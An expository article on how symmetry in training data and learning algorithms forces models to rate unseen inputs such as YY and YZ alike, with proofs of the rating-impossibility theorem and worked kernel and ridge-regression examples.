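# Symmetry in learning algorithms and training data, and the predictions it forces on unseen inputs

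## The question: can training without Y and Z tell YY from YZ?

A symmetry argument in machine learning predicts how a trained model will behave on inputs absent from its training data. It applies when some change to the inputs, such as swapping two letters or mirroring an image, leaves the training data unchanged, and the training procedure works the same way with or without that change. The trained model must then give the same answer for an input and its changed version, even when the correct answers differ. The standard example is a puzzle about two-letter words.

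Suppose that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words, and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. Is YY good? Is YZ? Most people will immediately say yes to YY and no to YZ, according to Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*. Neither Y nor Z appears in any of the eight words, but people can answer because the good words all repeat a letter and the bad ones do not. Many trained models rate YY and YZ alike. The claim about people is a little less certain than it sounds. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, posed an earlier version of the puzzle and did not know whether anyone had run that exact experiment, so they relied on analogous studies of speech sounds.

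Across the eight words, each of the four letters appears first in one good word and one bad word, and second in one good word and one bad word, so no single letter in either position carries any information about the answer. A learner can fit the examples perfectly by memorising the eight answers or by picking up the relation between the two letters. Calling YY bad would contradict none of the examples. The "right" answer to the puzzle follows from the rule people see in the examples, but the data alone do not force anyone to see that rule.

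### Identity effects in language

An *identity effect* is a rule by which an input is good exactly when its two parts are the same. Natural languages have closely related rules. The best known is reduplication, which repeats a word or part of a word to change its meaning. For example, Indonesian turns *buku*, "book", into the plural *buku-buku* (Gary Marcus, 2003, *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*). Hebrew has an opposite rule that requires adjacent consonants in a root to differ.

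English speakers reduplicate too, mostly without noticing. *Contrastive Focus Reduplication in English (The Salad-Salad Paper)* (Ghomeshi, Jackendoff and colleagues, 2004) collects examples from conversation, books and television scripts, such as "I'll make the tuna salad, and you make the SALAD–salad". The doubled word means ordinary green salad. In another example, a speaker asks whether a place is "AUCKLAND–Auckland", meaning the city in New Zealand. Because the pattern extends to place names, it does not look like a memorised list of pairs. To understand a doubled word, as Brugiapaglia and colleagues point out, a listener has to hear two utterances as the same word despite small differences in pronunciation. The two-letter puzzle isolates this judgement of sameness.

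### Inputs, ratings and learners

An *input*, w, is anything a model may have to judge. In this puzzle, each input is a two-letter word, so the set W of all inputs has 26 × 26 = 676 members. A *rating* is the number that a learner assigns to an input, such as 1 for "good", 0 for "bad", or a value in between if the learner is undecided. A *data set*, D, is a finite list of inputs paired with ratings. In the puzzle, D contains (AA, 1), (AG, 0) and six more pairs like these.

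In practice, training and rating are separate jobs. A training algorithm A takes the data set and returns the parameters Θ = A(D), which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model f then takes those parameters together with an input and returns the rating f(Θ, w). Training is slow and usually happens once, whereas rating is quick. Brugiapaglia and colleagues merge the two jobs into one function, the *learner*:

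L(D, w) = f(A(D), w)

So L(D, YY) is the rating a model gives YY after training on D, and the question is whether L(D, YY) is higher than L(D, YZ). Making D and w arguments of a single function lets us change both at once and compare the results. It also makes "learner" a name for the whole procedure, so two networks of identical design count as different learners if one trains for longer or receives its letters in a different form.

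The simplest learner that rates every word in D correctly is a lookup table. It returns the stored rating for any word in D and 0.5 for every other word. Then L(D, AA) = 1 and L(D, AG) = 0, which are correct, while L(D, YY) = L(D, YZ) = 0.5. This is expected of a table, so the useful question is which of the learners people actually use do no better on YY and YZ, and why.

The last term to define is a *map* τ, which is a function from inputs to inputs. For example, reversing the letters of a word is a map, with τ(AG) = GA. Applying τ to a data set D replaces each input with its image and keeps its rating, which gives a new data set τ(D), the image of D. Tupper and Shahriari apply reversal to a data set in which CC, AA and EE have rating 1 and GA, EH and RA have rating 0. Reversal leaves the doubled words unchanged and turns the other three into AG, HE and AR, which still have rating 0.

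For the puzzle, the useful map looks only at the second letter. It turns a final Y into Z and a final Z into Y, and it does nothing to any other word:

τ(xY) = xZ, τ(xZ) = xY, and τ(xy) = xy whenever y is neither Y nor Z

Hence τ(YY) = YZ, so τ maps a good word to a bad one. It leaves the eight training words unchanged because none ends in Y or Z, so τ(D) = D. Reversal would change D, because it would replace AG with GA.

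### Letters as vectors

A neural network operates on numbers, so each letter needs an *encoding*, a vector of numbers that represents it. The simplest choice is *one-hot encoding*, which reserves one position for each symbol and puts a 1 there and 0s everywhere else. With 26 letters, the vector for A has its 1 in position 1, Y has it in position 25 and Z has it in position 26. Concatenating the vectors for two letters gives a 52-entry vector for a two-letter word. YY has 1s in positions 25 and 51, and YZ has 1s in positions 25 and 52.

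An alphabet of only A, Y and Z keeps the vectors short enough to print:

- AA = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- YY = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- YZ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1)

If Y and Z never occur in training, the positions reserved for them hold 0 in every training vector. A second difficulty is that nothing in the vector for YY marks its two 1s as belonging to the same letter. A person sees one shape twice, but in the 52-position vector, positions 25 and 51 are no more alike than positions 25 and 52. Other encodings use several 1s per letter, so that Y shares some positions with letters that do occur in training, which changes the problem considerably.

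Once inputs are vectors, many maps can be written as multiplication by a matrix. Under one-hot encoding, the map that swaps a final Y and Z exchanges entries 51 and 52. The same swap needs a different matrix under a different encoding, and the type of matrix affects which training procedures are unaffected by the swap. Three types matter, and two-by-two examples are enough to show them.

| Type | First row | Second row | Image of (a, b) |
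|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (b, a) |
| Signed permutation | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | (−b, a) |
| Orthogonal | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) |

A permutation matrix only reorders coordinates. A *signed permutation* may also flip some of their signs. An *orthogonal matrix* rotates or reflects vectors and so preserves lengths and angles. The one in the table sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Every permutation matrix is a signed permutation with no signs flipped, and every signed permutation is orthogonal, but neither converse holds. The rotation in the table is not a signed permutation, because it raises the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of (1, 0) from 1 to 1.4, and a signed permutation leaves that sum unchanged. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate is none of these.

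How a network arrives at its parameters also matters. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on the training data, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times, and the stochastic version uses a randomly chosen batch of the data at each step.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty on large parameters to the error that training is meant to reduce, so that training favours the fit with the smaller penalty when two fits have equal error. The common penalties are the sum of the squared parameters (ℓ2) and the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1).

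*Random initialisation* draws the first parameter values for gradient descent from a probability distribution, often a normal distribution centred on zero. Two runs on the same data set can therefore end with different ratings for the same word, so L(D, w) is a random quantity.

### Where the question came from

Before the puzzle was stated formally, Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that the neural networks then popular in psychology could not extend a universal rule outside their *training space*. He defined an input made of yes-or-no features as inside this space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. After training on 101 and 011, 111 is inside the space but 110 is outside, because no training input ended in 0. Under one-hot encoding, YY is also outside, because no training vector has a 1 in position 25.

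Marcus trained networks to copy strings of binary digits, but only strings that ended in 0. When he gave the network a string of 1s, it changed the last digit to 0, whereas the people he asked informally expected the same string back. Gradient descent partly explains this. The data change an input's connections in proportion to the input's value, so if an input is always 0, the data never change its connections from their random initial values, though regularisation may shrink them. Marcus called the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction" that differs from the human one.

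In the later book chapter, Marcus is more careful than the slogan people took from this work, and he rejects the flat claim that such networks cannot represent rules. A network that receives a whole number through a single input and multiplies it by a weight of 1 copies every number correctly, including numbers absent from its training data. The problem arises when a variable is spread over many inputs, as a letter is under one-hot encoding. His argument also relies on functions like copying, where each new input needs its own output. Rating words as good or bad is different, because all 26 doubled words share the rating 1. His point about inputs that are always 0 applies to the puzzle, but the rest of his argument, about how networks train their separate outputs, does not obviously apply.

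Tupper and Shahriari thought that the critics had found a genuine limitation but described it badly. They complained that phrases such as "outside the training space" and "do not instantiate variables" had no formal definition, so nobody could check whether they applied to a particular algorithm. This is somewhat unfair to Marcus, who had defined the first phrase in 1998, though only relative to a chosen set of features. The complaint holds better for the second. Tupper and Shahriari dropped both phrases and asked how a learner L(D, w) responds to a reversible map on its inputs, which pairs each input with exactly one image and leaves none out.

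*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) removed that requirement and identified common training procedures to which the argument applies. The 2021 paper by the same three gave fuller proofs and added recurrent networks, which read a word one letter at a time. Both papers call the central theorem "rating impossibility for invariant learners". *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) extended the theorem to networks that operate on graphs.

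In 2025 Marcus was still defending his 1998 argument, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, but evidence on abstract patterns had begun to cast doubt on its broader versions. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern built from random tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The model completed a third example correctly 95% of the time. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task and found that even plain feedforward networks learned the rule when the data were varied enough. Both studies show success on a related task, but in the puzzle Y and Z appear nowhere in the training data. Yang and colleagues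 drew their tokens from the model's own vocabulary, and Li and Webb's hardest test reverses the roles of tokens that appeared in training.

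## The theorem, its proof and what it does not say

The prediction that a learner will rate YY and YZ alike follows from a theorem with two premises and a one-line proof. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state it for a data set D and a map τ from W to W such that

1. τ(D) = D (invariant data).

Then, for every learner L and every input w such that

2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w) (invariant learner),

the trained model gives w and its image the same rating: L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w). The proof is

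L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first equality follows from premise 1, because D and τ(D) are the same data set. The second follows from premise 2. The proof uses no facts about neural networks, vectors or probability.

Premise 2 compares two complete training runs. In one, the learner trains on D and rates w. In the other, someone has applied τ to everything in advance, so the learner trains on τ(D) and rates τ(w). The learner is invariant if both runs end with the same number. (If training involves random choices, the numbers agree only in distribution or on average, and the conclusion weakens to match.)

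*Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* points out that the theorem is informative only when τ(w) differs from w and neither input is in D. If τ(w) = w, the conclusion is trivial. If w is in D, then by premise 1 τ(w) is also in D with the same rating, so a learner that fits its data would rate the two alike anyway.

### How much invariance the proof needs

In the 2016 version of the theorem, Tupper and Shahriari required τ to be reversible (a bijection) and premise 2 to hold for every data set and every word. The proof uses neither condition, so Brugiapaglia and colleagues allow τ to be any map and note that the learner has to be invariant only for the D and w in question.

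This gain in generality is smaller than it looks, because when τ(D) = D, premise 2 for a single D and a single w is just the conclusion with τ(D) written in place of D. The theorem is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason to believe premise 2, and that reason usually comes from how a training procedure treats data sets in general. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove invariance for all D and w when they consider particular procedures.

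The maps that matter in practice are still reversible, because invariance under an irreversible map can prevent a learner from fitting its training data. For example, the map μ that turns a final Z into Y and changes nothing else gives μ(YZ) = μ(YY) = YY. If a learner is invariant under μ for every data set, then L(D, YZ) = L(μ(D), YY) = L(D, YY) for every D. Such a learner cannot fit a data set in which YY has rating 1 and YZ has rating 0.

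### YY and YZ, checked by hand

For the puzzle, let τ be the swap of final Y and Z, which leaves D unchanged. Setting w = YY gives L(D, YZ) = L(D, YY) for every learner invariant under τ. The same argument gives L(D, AZ) = L(D, AY), which forces no error because AY and AZ are both bad.

It matters that τ acts on the second position only. If it swapped Y and Z in both positions, the theorem would give L(D, YY) = L(D, ZZ) and L(D, YZ) = L(D, ZY), both of which hold even for a learner that applies the rule perfectly. The conclusion L(D, YY) = L(D, YZ) requires a learner whose ratings stay the same when the letters are renamed in the second position but not the first, in both the training data and the test words. A program that compares the two letters fails this condition. It gives YY the rating 1, but after training on τ(D), which equals D, it gives τ(YY) = YZ the rating 0. Tupper and Shahriari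 argue informally that a learner can avoid the conclusion only by checking the letters for identity or by somehow tying their processing together.

Kernel methods allow a check without the theorem. A *kernel* k is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method rates a new input w by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs:

f(w) = α₁k(w₁, w) + … + αₙk(wₙ, w)

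The weights α₁, …, αₙ depend only on the training data. *Kernel methods in machine learning* sets out the representer theorem, which guarantees that the best fit has this form for a large class of training problems. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) adds that many variants of gradient descent lead to the same form.

Many kernels depend only on the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Under one-hot encoding, the inner product of two words is the number of positions in which they have the same letter. So AA has inner product 2 with itself, 1 with AG and 0 with GG. YY and YZ both have inner product 0 with all eight training words, so every term in the weighted sum is the same for both, whatever the weights are.

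The numbers are small enough to work out in full for the kernel k = (1 + inner product)², which equals 9, 4 or 1 for words that agree in two, one or no positions. Each good word in D agrees in one position with exactly two bad words and in no position with any other good word, and the same is true with "good" and "bad" exchanged. So all good words get one weight, a, and all bad words get another, b. A good word's rating is then (9 + 3)a + (4 + 4 + 2)b, and an exact fit to the data requires

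12a + 10b = 1 and 10a + 12b = 0

The solution is a = 3/11 and b = −5/22. For YY, all eight similarities equal 1, so its rating is 4a + 4b = 2/11, or about 0.18. YZ has the same rating. AY agrees with AA and AG in the first position, so its rating is 7a + 7b = 7/22, or about 0.32. This learner fits all eight words perfectly but ranks the bad word AY above the good word YY.

The agreement with the theorem follows from how such a model is fitted. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 textbook, explains that fitting uses the training inputs only through their inner products with one another, which an orthogonal matrix leaves unchanged. For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (2023) proves premise 2 directly, showing that after an orthogonal matrix has acted on all the inputs, a new fit gives each transformed point the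 rating that the old fit gave the original.

### A language in which BA is good and AB is bad

Tupper and Shahriari give a second example with a much less surprising conclusion. Their invented language has ten letters, each with a sonority from 1 to 5. Sonority is roughly how close a speech sound is to a vowel. A and O have sonority 5, W and Y have 4, M and N have 3, V and Z have 2, and B and D have 1. A two-letter word is good if its sonority rises or stays level, so BA and BD are good and AB is bad.

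Let τ reverse the letters, and suppose that the learner is trained only on good words, each with rating 1. Reversal turns every rising word into a falling one, so D can be invariant only if all its words are level and it contains the reversal of each, as in AO, OA, BD, DB and MM. If the learner is also invariant under reversal, it must rate BA and AB alike, so it has not learned the rule. This is unsurprising, because level words contain no information about which direction is allowed, and the learner has no built-in preference for either.

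The puzzle about YY is formally the same as the other case, but it feels different because people see a pattern in the eight words that seems to determine the answer.

### Invariant learner, invariant data, invariant predictor

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) observes that machine learning papers use "invariance" for several related things. This theorem involves three of them. Invariance of the data is a property of D alone. Invariance of the learner relates the result of training on D to the result of training on τ(D), and some papers call a learner with this property equivariant. An invariant predictor is a single trained model that gives w and τ(w) the same rating for every w. The theorem derives the predictor's invariance from the other two, neither of which is enough alone.

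In the table, τ swaps Y and Z in the final position. The "extended" data are the eight words plus YY, rated 1, and YZ, rated 0.

| Learner | Data | Learner invariant? | Data invariant? | Ratings of YY and YZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Eight words | Yes | Yes | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Lookup table | Extended | Yes | No | 1 and 0 |
| Program that compares the letters | Eight words | No | Yes | 1 and 0 |
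| Lookup table, averaged over w and τ(w) | Extended | Yes | No | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last row is an invariant predictor by construction. It averages the stored ratings of a word and its image, so it would rate YY and YZ alike after any training. Engineers build models like this when they know that the correct answer does not change under τ, for instance when a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. An invariant learner can rate a word and its image differently. For example, the plain lookup table gets both words right with the extended data.

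### Many maps at once

Usually several maps satisfy the premises. Let G be the set of all reversible maps τ such that τ(D) = D and the learner is invariant under τ for every data set and input. G is a *group*, meaning that it contains the map that changes nothing, the result of applying any two of its members in succession, and the map that undoes any member. Only the last property takes a moment to check. If τ(D) = D, undoing τ on both sides gives D = τ⁻¹(D). Since the learner is invariant under τ for every data set and input, we can apply that invariance to τ⁻¹(D′) and τ⁻¹(w), which gives L(D′, w) = L(τ⁻¹(D′), τ⁻¹(w)) for any D′ and w. This step requires τ to be reversible, although the proof of the theorem does not.

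The *orbit* of an input w is the set of all inputs that members of G can turn it into. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) uses this standard definition for the different ways of writing the same question. The theorem applies to each member of G, so the trained model gives every input in an orbit the same rating. If a target rule assigns different ratings to two inputs in the same orbit, the learner cannot reach that rule from D, however long it trains.

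In the puzzle, 22 of the 26 letters are unseen. Suppose that the learner is invariant under any rearrangement of those 22 letters in the first position, and separately under any rearrangement of them in the second, as the kernel method above is. The 676 words then fall into 25 orbits:

- 16 orbits of one word each, for the words made only of A, G, L and M
- 4 orbits of 22 words, each with a fixed seen letter first and an unseen letter second
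- 4 orbits of 22 words with the positions the other way round
- 1 orbit of 484 words made only of unseen letters

All 484 words in the last orbit get the same rating, and 22 of them are doubled. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are feedforward networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) summarises the proof: for any two strings of unseen symbols, some rearrangement of the unseen symbols turns one string into the other and leaves all strings of seen symbols unchanged.

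The sizes of the orbits also affect how one should test such a learner. A model that calls all 484 words bad is right about 462 of them (95%) without having learned anything about doubling. It would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of doubled and mixed words.

Physicists call this kind of reasoning Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie's 1894 work on crystals. It holds that an asymmetry in effects must be found in their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* compares it to the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bundles of hay because it has no reason to choose either. Here the data set is the cause and the trained model is the effect. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, prove a version for any function f that respects a group, in which every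 symmetry of an input x is also a symmetry of f(x). An effect can still be more symmetric than its cause, as when a learner rates everything 0.5. Norton (2016), in *Curie's Truism*, argues that the principle is a tautology of the form "A; if A then B; therefore B", and that the only difficulty is deciding whether a given case fits it. The same can fairly be said of rating impossibility, where the invariant data are A and the learner's invariance is "if A then B". Norton's example of a radioactive atom also applies. The emitted particle breaks the symmetry by flying off in one direction, but the probabilities of the directions remain symmetric. Similarly, a single randomly initialised network may happen to prefer YY.

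### When the map also exchanges the ratings

A small change to the proof covers maps that turn good words into bad ones within the training data. Write τ*(D) for the data set that contains (τ(w), 1 − r) for every pair (w, r) in D. Suppose that τ*(D) = D, and that the learner treats the two labels evenly, so that L(τ*(D), τ(w)) = 1 − L(D, w). Then

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ*(D), τ(w)) = 1 − L(D, w)

The ratings of w and τ(w) now add up to 1, so the learner can get both right. But if τ(w) = w, the equation becomes L(D, w) = 1 − L(D, w), and the rating must be 1/2.

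The sonority language shows both effects. Let D contain BA and MO with rating 1, and AB and OM with rating 0. Reversing the words and exchanging the ratings gives the same four pairs. An invariant learner may therefore rate ZW at 0.9 and WZ at 0.1, which ranks them correctly. But it must rate AA at 1/2 because AA is its own reversal, even though AA is a good word in this language.

The eight-word puzzle has a map of this kind as well, though it takes some looking to find. Let σ turn A into G, G into L, L into M and M into A, and leave the other 22 letters alone. Define ρ(xy) = yσ(x), so ρ moves the second letter to the front and puts the changed first letter behind it. Starting from AA, repeated use of ρ gives

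AA → AG → GG → GL → LL → LM → MM → MA → AA

Good and bad words alternate all the way round, so ρ*(D) = D. Since ρ(YY) = YY as well, any learner that is invariant under ρ with the ratings exchanged must rate YY at exactly 1/2. If the learner is also invariant under swapping final Y and Z, it must rate YZ at 1/2 too.

The kernel method gave YY 0.18, which is consistent with the theorem because the method breaks the premise about labels. Far from the training data its ratings drift towards 0, which is also the code for "bad", so it does not treat the labels evenly. If the code for "bad" is −1 instead, the two equations become 12a + 10b = 1 and 10a + 12b = −1, so a = 1/2 and b = −1/2. The rating of YY is then 4a + 4b = 0, halfway between good and bad.

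Smidt and colleagues found a similar forced compromise with outputs that are shapes. They used networks that respect rotations, so that rotating the input rotates the output the same way. One network quickly learned to deform a rectangle into a square. They trained another to deform a square into a rectangle, but it failed, and its output gave equal weight to a rectangle along the x axis and one along the y axis. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged and exchanges the two rectangles, so the network had to give them equal weight. When they also let training adjust some extra inputs, those inputs came to distinguish the x direction from the y direction, and the network could then fit the rectangle.

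### What does not follow

Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that if YY and YZ get equal ratings, at least one of the ratings is wrong. The other can be right, since a learner that calls both words good is right about YY. If the common rating is r, the squared errors on the two words are (1 − r)² and r². Their sum is at least 1/2, with equality only at r = 1/2. The theorem does not determine r, and the two versions of the kernel method give it different values.

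The theorem also does not imply that the learner is defective. Tupper and Shahriari make this point about their sonority example, but it applies more widely. Applying τ to any rule that fits D gives another rule that fits D equally well, since τ leaves D unchanged. In the puzzle, the partner of "good if the letters match" is the same rule with four exceptions: YZ and ZY are good, and YY and ZZ are bad. This second rule is ugly and nobody would guess it, but it is consistent with the eight words. A learner that rates YY above YZ will succeed under the natural rule and fail under the ugly one, so its success depends on a preference that it did not get from the data. People evidently have such a preference. Whether a learner ought to have it depends on which rules it is likely to encounter.

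Whether more data would help depends on what the data contain. In the sonority language, a single rising word breaks premise 1. If D contains BA with rating 1 but not AB, then τ(D) contains AB with rating 1 but not BA. In the puzzle, D could include all 576 words that avoid Y and Z, and τ would still leave it unchanged. Adding words with Y or Z only in the first position, such as YA, would also preserve the invariance. Adding AY with rating 0 would break it, since τ(D) would contain AZ instead. The proof that the learner must fail would then no longer apply, but that would not prove that the learner will succeed.

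The theorem does not limit what a model can represent. A network with one hidden layer of 26 units can compute the identity rule exactly under one-hot encoding. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the ith entries of the two letters' vectors, unit i computes max(0, uᵢ + vᵢ − 1), and the output is the sum over all units. This sum is 1 if the letters match and 0 otherwise, including for Y and Z. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* makes the more general point that weights that would generalise to unseen symbols exist, but training does not find them.

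## When the training data count as unchanged

Reading through the training set may not be enough to check the premise τ(D) = D. Data can satisfy it in more than one way, some of them fragile, and what belongs in D is not always obvious.

### Fixed word by word or fixed by balance

Training data are fixed *word by word* when a transformation leaves every training word unchanged. In the puzzle, swapping final Y and Z changes none of the eight training words. Tupper and Shahriari give another example, in which BB, GG and EE have ratings 1, 2 and 0. Reversing the letters leaves each word the same, so the data would be unchanged whatever the ratings were.

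Data can also be fixed *by balance*. In Tupper and Shahriari's example, BG and GB have rating 1, and EA and AE have rating 2. Reversal turns each word into another training word with the same rating, so the collection of word-rating pairs stays the same. The ratings matter here, because reversal would change the data if GB had rating 0 instead of 1.

The proof of rating impossibility treats both cases alike, but balance is much easier to lose. A map that moves no word in D moves no word in any part of D either, so one can delete, repeat or reorder examples without affecting the premise. With balanced data, deleting GB is enough to break it. (Engineers sometimes create balance on purpose by adding the image of every example, which is a form of data augmentation.)

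*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) reports an experiment that depends on this fragility. The test set contained every sample that a certain reflection leaves in place, and the training set contained the rest, which formed mirrored pairs. The kernel method failed to generalise to the test set. Removing training samples without their partners restored generalisation with both kernels tested, but moving whole pairs out of the training set did not. Rating impossibility alone does not predict this failure, because each test input is its own image, which makes the theorem's conclusion trivial. The version in which the map also changes the ratings is a more likely explanation, since it can force a compromise on inputs that are their own image.

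### Unchanged in distribution only

Sometimes the process that generates the data has a symmetry that the sample lacks. Suppose a source produces AB and BA equally often, both with rating 0. In 100 independent draws, the chance of exactly 50 of each is about 8%, and the two counts differ by about 8 on average. So when τ reverses each word, τ(D) usually differs from D, although the two data sets are equally probable. An invariant learner therefore gives w and τ(w) the same average rating over many such samples, but a model trained on one sample may well rate them differently.

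*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of symmetry by training a separate classifier to tell original inputs from inputs transformed by a randomly chosen member of the group. If the distribution is invariant, no classifier can reliably beat an accuracy of 1/2. If only j of the r inputs in an orbit occur, all equally often, the best possible accuracy is 1 − j/(2r). For photographs that are always upright, with the group of rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, this gives 7/8. The best classifier is wrong only on "transformed" photographs that were rotated by 0°.

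The classifier receives inputs without their ratings, so an accuracy of 1/2 does not establish the theorem's premise. If YY and YZ were equally common in a data set, they would be symmetric in the data the classifier receives, even if one had rating 1 and the other 0.

### Why richer data are fixed by fewer maps

Brugiapaglia and colleagues remark that the richer a data set is, the fewer maps leave it unchanged. This must be true for maps that leave each word in the data unchanged, because every new word adds a condition without removing any.

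In the puzzle, the number of maps that leave the training data unchanged falls quickly as more letters appear in the second position. A map that rearranges the alphabet only in that position leaves every training word unchanged if it moves only letters that never come second in training. If four letters come second in training, the other 22 can be rearranged in 22! (about 10²¹) ways. If all but Y and Z do, only the swap of Y and Z and the map that does nothing remain. With 25 letters seen, only the map that does nothing is left. This is why Tupper and Shahriari write that certain algorithms cannot learn an identity rule without training on words that contain virtually all the letters.

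With balance, the remark describes a tendency and has exceptions, since a new word can also supply a missing partner.

### A two-letter alphabet worked in full

*Ridge regression* is a linear model trained with an ℓ2 penalty. With only the letters A and B, one-hot encoded in each position, it has four parameters: one each for A first, B first, A second and B second. A word's rating is the sum of its two parameters, with no constant (bias) term. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus the sum of the squared parameters.

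Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give the solution as a matrix formula, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the training inputs, y lists their target ratings and λ is the penalty, here 1. An equivalent condition is easier to use by hand. At the solution, each parameter equals the sum of the errors (target minus predicted rating) over the training words that use it.

Let τ reverse the letters. The learner is invariant under τ because reversal only reorders the coordinates, which changes neither the errors nor the penalty.

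Suppose first that D contains AA and BB, each with rating 1. Each of the four parameters occurs in exactly one training word, so all four have the same value p, which satisfies p = 1 − 2p. Hence p = 1/3, and every word gets the rating 2/3, including AB and BA. The symmetry maps each training word to itself, and the two unseen words get equal ratings, as the theorem requires.

Now add AB with rating 0. The solution becomes

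- A first: 1/7, B first: 3/7
- A second: 3/7, B second: 1/7

The remaining errors are 3/7 for AA, 3/7 for BB and −2/7 for AB. The parameter for A in first position applies to AA and AB, and their errors add up to its value, 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. The same check works for the other three parameters. AB now has a rating of 2/7 and BA has a rating of 6/7.

The ratings now differ, but BA, a bad word under the identity rule, is rated higher than the good words AA and BB, which have 4/7 each. AB and BA together use each of the four parameters once, as do AA and BB, so the two pairs must have the same total rating whatever the training data. Breaking the premise made it possible to separate AB from BA, but this model cannot represent the identity rule.

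If we also add BA with rating 0, reversal leaves the data unchanged again, this time because it swaps AB and BA, which have the same rating. All four words then get 2/5. Adding an example can therefore restore a symmetry that the smaller data set lacked.

Another map reverses the word and then exchanges the letters A and B. It swaps AA and BB, and keeps AB and BA as they are. It leaves all three data sets unchanged, so AA and BB have equal ratings in each.

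### What belongs in the data set

The symmetry must also preserve the number of copies of each training example, unless the learner ignores repetition, as a lookup table does. Suppose AB occurs twice in the last data set and the other three words once. The set of distinct pairs is still symmetric under reversal, but ridge regression sums the errors over every copy, so AB counts double. AB's rating falls to 6/23 (0.26), and BA's rises to 10/23 (0.43).

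Brugiapaglia and colleagues define a data set as a finite list. If the order of the list affects the learner, τ(D) = D requires each entry to stay the same, and balance is no longer enough. Ridge regression gives the same answer in any order, and Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, assume this of all the learners they study. Order can matter for gradient descent that goes through the examples in a fixed sequence. For example, if the same linear model has no penalty and starts with all parameters at 0, it can make one pass through AB → 1, AA → 0 and BA → 1, with a step size that fits each word exactly at its update. It then rates AC at 1/4 and CA at 3/8, where C is an unseen letter. A pass in the opposite order exchanges the two ratings. Tupper and Shahriari treat the order of the words as one source of randomness in training, so their result is about averages.

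*Pretraining.* Suppose a network has trained on ordinary English text before it trains on the eight words of the puzzle. The puzzle's words contain neither Y nor Z, but many more English words end in Y than in Z. If we count the English text as part of D, swapping final Y and Z changes D, so premise 1 fails. If we instead count the pretrained parameters as part of the learner, the learner may treat Y and Z differently from the start, so we no longer have a reason to believe premise 2. Symbols invented for an experiment can have the same problem if they share tokens with the earlier text.

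D includes any side information the learner receives. In Tupper and Shahriari's sonority language, for example, Y has sonority 4 and Z has 2, so a learner given a table of sonorities can distinguish the two letters even if neither occurs in its training words. D also includes the ratings of any words used for tuning. If an engineer chooses the penalty by checking which value does best on YY and YZ, the ratings of those words influence the trained model.

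### Data that are almost unchanged

Real data sets rarely satisfy τ(D) = D exactly, so it is useful to know what happens when they nearly do. For an invariant learner, premise 2 lets us replace L(D, w) with L(τ(D), τ(w)), which gives

L(D, w) − L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) − L(D, τ(w))

The difference between the ratings of w and τ(w) after one training run (the left side) equals the change in a single input's rating when the model is retrained on the mapped data (the right side). In the ridge example with AB → 0, the mapped data contain BA → 0 instead. Retraining on them lowers the rating of BA from 6/7 to 2/7. This change of −4/7 equals the rating of AB minus that of BA in the original model.

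Suppose D and τ(D) differ in k examples, and replacing one example never changes any prediction by more than β. If the order of examples does not matter, we can turn D into τ(D) in k replacements, so training on τ(D) instead of D changes any prediction by at most kβ. A training word whose partner is missing adds 1 to k. A pair with unequal ratings, such as YY → 1 and YZ → 0 under the swap of final Y and Z, adds 2.

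Bousquet and Elisseeff supply a value of β for kernel methods that minimise the average loss over m examples plus λ times the squared norm of the fitted function (a measure of its size). Their bound uses two constants. The loss on an example changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction, and no input has a kernel value with itself above κ². Let Δ be the change in the fitted function when one removes a training input wᵢ. Comparing the two minimisers gives

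2‖Δ‖² ≤ (σ/λm) |Δ(wᵢ)|

A function of norm ‖Δ‖ is nowhere larger than κ‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ σκ/(2λm), and no prediction moves by more than σκ²/(2λm). Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, which doubles the figure:

β = σκ²/(λm), and so the gap is at most kσκ²/(λm)

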